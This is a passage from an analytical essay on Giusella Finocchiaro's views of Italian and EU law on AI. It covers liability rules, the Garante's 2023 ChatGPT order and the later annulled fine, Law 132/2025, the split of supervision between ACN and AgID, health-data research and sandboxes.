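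The role of accountability is also unclear. Suppose the courier proves that it took every suitable precaution. If that is a defence, the pedestrian again gets nothing, and the model amounts to fault liability with the burden of proof reversed. If it isn't a defence, liability is strict, and the precautions help the courier only by preventing accidents. Her call for a complete break with subjective elements suggests strict liability, but her emphasis on proving precautions suggests that she would allow the defence.

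### The AI Liability Directive

Finocchiaro complained that the proposed AI Act postponed the question of liability, which she called the most delicate one. The Commission dealt with it separately in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed on 28 September 2022. The directive would have required courts to presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. It would also have given victims a right to see evidence about high-risk systems.

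Finocchiaro objected that the proposed directive was minimum harmonisation, because it dealt only with proof in fault-based claims. She wanted a new, general model of liability. Her description was accurate, but she gave the proposal too little credit. The injured pedestrian's biggest obstacle may well be getting the robot's records. If the robot had counted as high-risk, the directive would have helped the pedestrian get them, though she would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

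In 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and it has since done so. Bomprezzi blames the text's complexity, its excessive reliance on presumptions and the difficulty of fitting it into different national systems. The EU therefore abandoned the modest measure Finocchiaro had criticised without adopting the ambitious one she wanted. Bomprezzi cites a July 2025 study for the European Parliament that calls the wider change in EU policy "the great reversal". In 2017 the Parliament wanted liability to be the centre of AI law, with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but since 2021 the EU has relied mainly on safety duties that companies must meet in advance.

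### What victims can use now

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closest to what Finocchiaro asked for. It makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product, a point lawyers disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. It also covers psychological harm, loss of data, and defects caused by an update or the lack of one. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after the sale when judging whether it is defective. They may presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

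The claim still depends on a defect, and an AI system can cause harm without having one. An obstacle detector that misses one pedestrian in ten million may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and so not defective. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program can't claim under it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. Italy has left itself little time. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Consiglio ministri* lists the draft decree on the cabinet's agenda for 4 August. On 16 September the Chamber of Deputies' Justice Committee was still hearing a consumer group, lawyers and law professors on the draft, according to Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026). If Italy misses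 the deadline, the pedestrian can't invoke the new rules directly against the robot's manufacturer, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

The Italian Civil Code fills part of the gap. Its general rule, Article 2043, applies to anyone who causes unjust harm intentionally or negligently, so the pedestrian would again have to prove fault. Article 2050 is more useful to her because anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity must pay for it unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to prevent it. Bonamini argues that the use of AI can create the kind of lawful risk that this article covers. He also cites two 2025 judgments in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, treated liability under the article as strict.

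Article 2050 looks much like Finocchiaro's model, including the uncertainty about the defence, and it has been in the Civil Code since 1942. Until 2018, Italy's data protection code applied it to harm from the processing of personal data. But a judge first has to accept that the activity is dangerous. Operating a robot on a crowded pavement may qualify, but using a program to rank CVs probably does not.

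Law 132/2025 added a third source of rules. It gave the government twelve months to issue decrees that protect people harmed by AI, including through rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes. The government used this power in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September. The decree's main changes, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), are that victims can obtain technical documents about the system, sue in a court near their home and claim directly from the defendant's insurer, and that courts presume a causal link between a breach of the rules and the harm. Studio Cataldi's *IA* adds that the documents can cover risk management and human oversight, and that a judge may draw conclusions from a defendant's refusal to produce them.

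Much of this resembles the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, so Italy now has a national version of the approach that Finocchiaro found too limited. The presumption helps victims only if there was a breach. Victims who need to rely on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will have to wait, because those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The direct claim is no use if the defendant has no insurance. Sara Calì and Maurizio Hazan pointed out in NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) that the draft decree introduced the claim without obliging anyone to buy insurance. Insurers also don't know what to charge. In Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, Antonio Rosario De Pascalis, head of research at the insurance regulator IVASS, said that they lack solid data on how often advanced AI causes harm and how much that harm costs. He was even more concerned that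 a single error in a model used by thousands of companies could lead to many claims at once. The lack of data would also be a problem for Finocchiaro's model, because any company that has to carry a risk needs some idea of its size.

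## How does she think Italy should apply European rules on data and AI?

Finocchiaro wants Italy to apply EU rules consistently with the other member states, and to use the little freedom those rules leave to make data and testing more accessible. She had to take a position on a specific case in spring 2023, when the Garante intervened against OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

### The ChatGPT order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed data about some users' conversations and subscribers' payments. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) reported the Garante's two main objections, that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and that it had no legal ground for collecting so much of it to train its models. According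 to its later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, the Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate answers and had no age filter. The order restricted data processing but did not block access to the website, and OpenAI itself switched the service off in Italy.

On 1 April Finocchiaro and Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan, commented on the order in *Il Sole 24 Ore*. They attributed the breaches to a weak privacy culture and warned that Europe's response could fragment. They also asked for EU rules that covered generative AI, systems that produce text or images.

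The first point doesn't fit easily with the third. The GDPR already required a privacy notice and a legal ground, so the Garante was enforcing existing law. A new law would not have improved OpenAI's privacy notice. Even with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the GDPR still governs whether a developer may train a model on personal data.

The warning about fragmentation was better founded. The GDPR normally prevents it through a "one-stop shop". A company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, which leads the case and consults the others. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so every national authority could act against it separately and set its own conditions.

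But the same gap is the best argument for the Garante's decision to act alone, because there was no lead authority to wait for. The order also produced results quickly. OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. It had to:

- explain to everyone whose data it had used for training, including people who had never opened ChatGPT, how it used them;
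- let people object to that use, and correct or erase false information about them;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and choose either consent or "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the person's rights;
- ask users in Italy to confirm that they were adults.

The other two conditions were a plan for real age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante left the choice of legal ground to OpenAI under the principle of accountability, which is the method Finocchiaro recommends for AI law in general.

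ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI would also offer a form for people across the EU to refuse the use of their data for training, so other countries benefited from Italy's order. Meanwhile, the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate their work, had set up a task force on ChatGPT. Italy therefore seems to have sped up a common response by acting alone, though Italians went without the service for four weeks.

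On the day it returned, *Il Sole 24 Ore* printed *Strumenti e consapevolezza necessari per proteggere i diritti degli europei* (2023), another article by Finocchiaro and Pollicino, this time with the journalist Luca De Biase. The three rejected the idea of stopping innovation. They thought the legal tools for protecting people existed only in part. The GDPR's right concerning fully automated decisions was one such tool, but they found no rule that clearly ensured that someone would answer for an AI system or be able to explain it.

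They thought that what Europe lacked most was public awareness. ChatGPT writes so persuasively that people believe its answers even though nobody has checked them, and they wanted education to address this problem because certification could not. This is sensible advice for people who read chatbot answers, but it is less useful to people whose data OpenAI has collected from the web, because being well informed does not prevent that collection.

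### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante finished its investigation in November 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that the company had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not shown that it identified a legal ground before training, had given people too little information, had no system for checking ages, and had not run the campaign required in April 2023.

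OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it because the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. The Irish data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante opened the proceedings that led to the fine. The judge held that the Irish authority was responsible for the case from 15 February onwards.

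The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by that date, and had sent only the continuing ones to Dublin. The judge relied instead on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority if nobody has made a final decision. The judge added that the Garante's distinction would make a court examine the violations themselves before it knew which authority was competent, and could split one case between two countries.

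The judgment doesn't clear OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the law scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether the company had complied with the GDPR. The judgment doesn't cast doubt on the 2023 emergency order either. The judge also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the later proceedings, and noted that the GDPR still lets a national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases.

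The outcome both supports and complicates Finocchiaro's warning about fragmentation. The Garante's separate case failed after three years because one authority should have been leading it. But having a single lead authority also has a weakness, because a company under investigation can apparently move its case to another country by opening an office there before the decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted only one GDPR fine over generative AI in Europe, which was the fine in this case, so after the judgment there were none.

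### Finding a lawful route for data

More broadly, Finocchiaro thinks the law must find legitimate ways for data to reach AI systems. In her view, asking everyone mentioned on a website for consent is impossible, and a developer that can't use European data may train its models on data from elsewhere. But she doesn't treat everything online as free to use. Studio Legale Finocchiaro lists an article of hers from February 2025 in whose title she calls the line between availability and use crucial.

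European authorities have moved some way in this direction. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training a model, but only after the developer shows that it needs the data and weighs its interest against people's rights. The Commission's 2025 proposal would add a similar rule to the GDPR.

Law 132/2025 directs public authorities to make high-quality data easier to obtain for researchers and for companies that develop or use AI. This is an aim and does not give any company a right to particular data. The law also gave the government twelve months to write rules on the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI. Health research is the only area where the law itself provides a specific route to data, and Finocchiaro singled it out when parliament asked for her opinion.

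### Her evidence on the AI bill

She submitted written evidence to the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025 on bill C. 2316, which others had written. Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) names Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio as the bill's sponsors. The Senate had passed the bill on 20 March, and it gave final approval on 17 September after the Chamber amended the text. Where the law matches her evidence, it is usually because she had endorsed what was already in the bill.

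She started from the view that the AI Act leaves national legislators little room. Parliament evidently agreed. Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale* notes that under Article 3(5) the Italian law adds no obligations to the European ones. An earlier draft went further, and the legal scholar Burelli records that the European Commission gave an opinion on two of its articles. One of them would have required an "AI" mark on machine-made content, but the final law does not include this requirement.

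Italy has more room to legislate outside the AI Act's subject matter, however. The Act regulates AI systems as products and contains little on crime, copyright or the professions, and Italy legislated on all of these. Lawyers and accountants, for example, must now tell clients about the AI systems they use in their work. This is a new duty in practice, although it applies to the professional rather than the software.

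### Who should supervise AI?

The bill divided supervision between ACN and AgID, and Finocchiaro told the deputies that this would require close coordination with the Garante and other authorities. The final law keeps the division. ACN inspects AI systems and imposes penalties, while AgID oversees the bodies that certify them. The Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator Consob and the insurance regulator IVASS supervise AI in finance, and the Garante keeps its powers over personal data.

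If the program that ranks job applicants starts to reject women more often than men, ACN may ask whether the start-up tested its training data for bias, as the AI Act will require. The Garante may ask whether the supermarket had a legal ground for using the applicants' data and whether a person really took the decisions. Coordination matters because both authorities need the same logs and may reach different conclusions about the same fault.

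The law creates a coordination committee in the prime minister's office, made up of the heads of the two agencies and the government's digital department. The financial regulators join when their field is under discussion. The law does not list the Garante as a member, so it only partly meets her request.

Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, argued that an independent authority should be in charge of AI instead of a government agency, and that dividing the powers would cause confusion. In CINI's *AI Act quali prospettive per l'Italia*, Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante's board, called for a clear line between promoting AI and protecting people from it. He wanted this especially where the state itself uses AI, because the agencies would be supervising the government that funds them. Under Law 132/2025, both agencies must promote AI as well as police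 it.

According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il Garante*, the Garante's president thought his own authority was the most coherent choice because AI affects fundamental rights so widely. He was asking for more power for his institution, but the AI Act partly supports his view. For high-risk systems used by the police, border authorities and courts, the Act requires supervision by the data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. Parliament elects the Garante's members, while ACN and AgID answer to the government.

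The agencies had the advantage of existing staff and technical expertise, and checking whether software is safe and accurate takes engineers as well as privacy lawyers. A new authority would have needed money and probably years to become effective.

Spain created AESIA, an agency solely for supervising AI, in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. That gives companies a more obvious place to go than in Italy. But AESIA belongs to the ministry for digital transformation, so it is no more independent of the government than ACN is. Under a Spanish bill of March 2025, the data protection authority and the judiciary's governing council would also supervise some uses of AI.

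### Health research and sandboxes

Finocchiaro called the bill's approach to health research "extremely positive". The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest defined by law. Law 132/2025 uses the public interest exception. It declares that processing data to develop AI for prevention, diagnosis and treatment is in the public interest when public bodies, non-profit organisations or recognised research hospitals do it. A private health company qualifies if it takes part in a project with one of them.

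Suppose a hospital in Bologna wants to use 20,000 old chest scans to train a program to find tumours. Some of the patients have died and others have moved. If the hospital needed consent, it would have to trace them all, and those it failed to find would be missing from the data, which could make the program less accurate for people like them. Under the new law, it can remove the names, post a general notice on its website and reuse the scans without asking the patients again. It must first notify the Garante, and it may begin after 30 days unless the Garante blocks the project.

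This puts patients' privacy at risk. Removing names doesn't make a scan anonymous, because a rare condition, a date and a hospital may be enough to identify someone, and patients who never see the notice can't object. The main safeguard is the 30 days the Garante has to review what hospitals send, which will protect patients only if it has the staff to do so.

Finocchiaro was less enthusiastic after the law was published. In *Italian law is moving towards simplification, especially in the health sector*, Finocchiaro (2025) described the research rules as "an opening, not yet a simplification" and wrote that much remained to be done. This is compatible with her earlier judgment. The law removes the need for fresh consent, which was the hardest obstacle, but hospitals still have to apply the GDPR, the Italian data protection code and the new law together.

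She also told the deputies that regulatory sandboxes fit within the discretion the EU leaves to member states. The AI Act requires every state to have at least one, alone or jointly with other states, but the state decides much about how to run it. A company in a sandbox agrees a testing plan with the authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaching the AI Act during the test, although it must still compensate anyone it harms. A sandbox can also be another lawful route for data, because the Act allows personal data to be reused there for certain public-interest projects under strict conditions.

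Under the Italian law, ACN and AgID jointly run the sandboxes, with a separate scheme for health. In her article, Finocchiaro calls the sandboxes a great opportunity for industry, universities and researchers to test rules as well as technology. This fits her general argument, because legislators who can watch a system in use have less need to guess its dangers in advance.

### AI as a tool

The last theme of her evidence was that AI is a tool, so authorship must remain human and people must make the decisions in medicine, public administration and the courts. Law 132/2025 requires the same in all four areas. Doctors make the final decision about treatment, and patients have a right to know that AI was involved. An official who uses AI remains solely responsible for the decision. Only a judge may interpret the law, assess the evidence and decide the case.

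In a 2024 journal article, *L'intelligenza artificiale nell'ambito giudiziario*, Finocchiaro examined whether AI could replace lawyers and judges. The article cites the AI Act's principle that AI may support a judge but a human must make the final decision. She returned to the subject in April 2025 in an article that Studio Legale Finocchiaro lists as *Se l'intelligenza artificiale inventa le sentenze* ("If artificial intelligence invents court rulings").

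The problem had just reached a court in Florence, where a lawyer in a case about counterfeit goods cited rulings that did not exist. Futura Network's *Giudici AI* reports that the law firm had taken them from ChatGPT without checking. The other side asked the court to penalise this as litigation in bad faith or with gross negligence. The court refused because it regarded the failure to check as a mistake rather than a deliberate act.

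The Florence case also shows a limit of the tool principle. A human lawyer was responsible for the document throughout, and the false rulings still reached the judge. The principle is valuable because it establishes who must answer for a mistake, but it doesn't make anyone check the machine's work. A hospital doctor with five minutes per patient may approve a program's diagnosis as readily as the law firm accepted ChatGPT's citations.

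Finocchiaro writes that the author of a work of art is always the human being, and she borrows the musician Jean-Michel Jarre's description of AI as a "paintbrush 3.0". The law, however, protects a work made with the help of AI only if it results from the author's own intellectual effort. Someone who types a six-word prompt and accepts the first picture may not meet that test, in which case the picture has no legal author and anyone can copy it.

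She also welcomed the new crime of spreading harmful deepfakes, and said that an AI commission she belongs to had proposed it. This is presumably the commission on AI and the news media. The proposal is her clearest link to a provision of the law, and is separate from her evidence to the deputies.

### The decrees

Much of Law 132/2025 takes effect only through later decrees. Those already issued include Legislative Decree 160, which covers face recognition and liability, and the Labour Ministry's decree on its observatory. In June 2026 a headline in Il Sole 24 Ore described Italy's measures as Europe's first implementation package for the AI Act.

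Progress is less clear on the parts that matter most to Finocchiaro. The Health Ministry was supposed to issue a decree within 120 days on simpler procedures for using personal data in research, including the special testing spaces for health. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave each state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, and as of December it is uncertain whether Italy's is open to companies.
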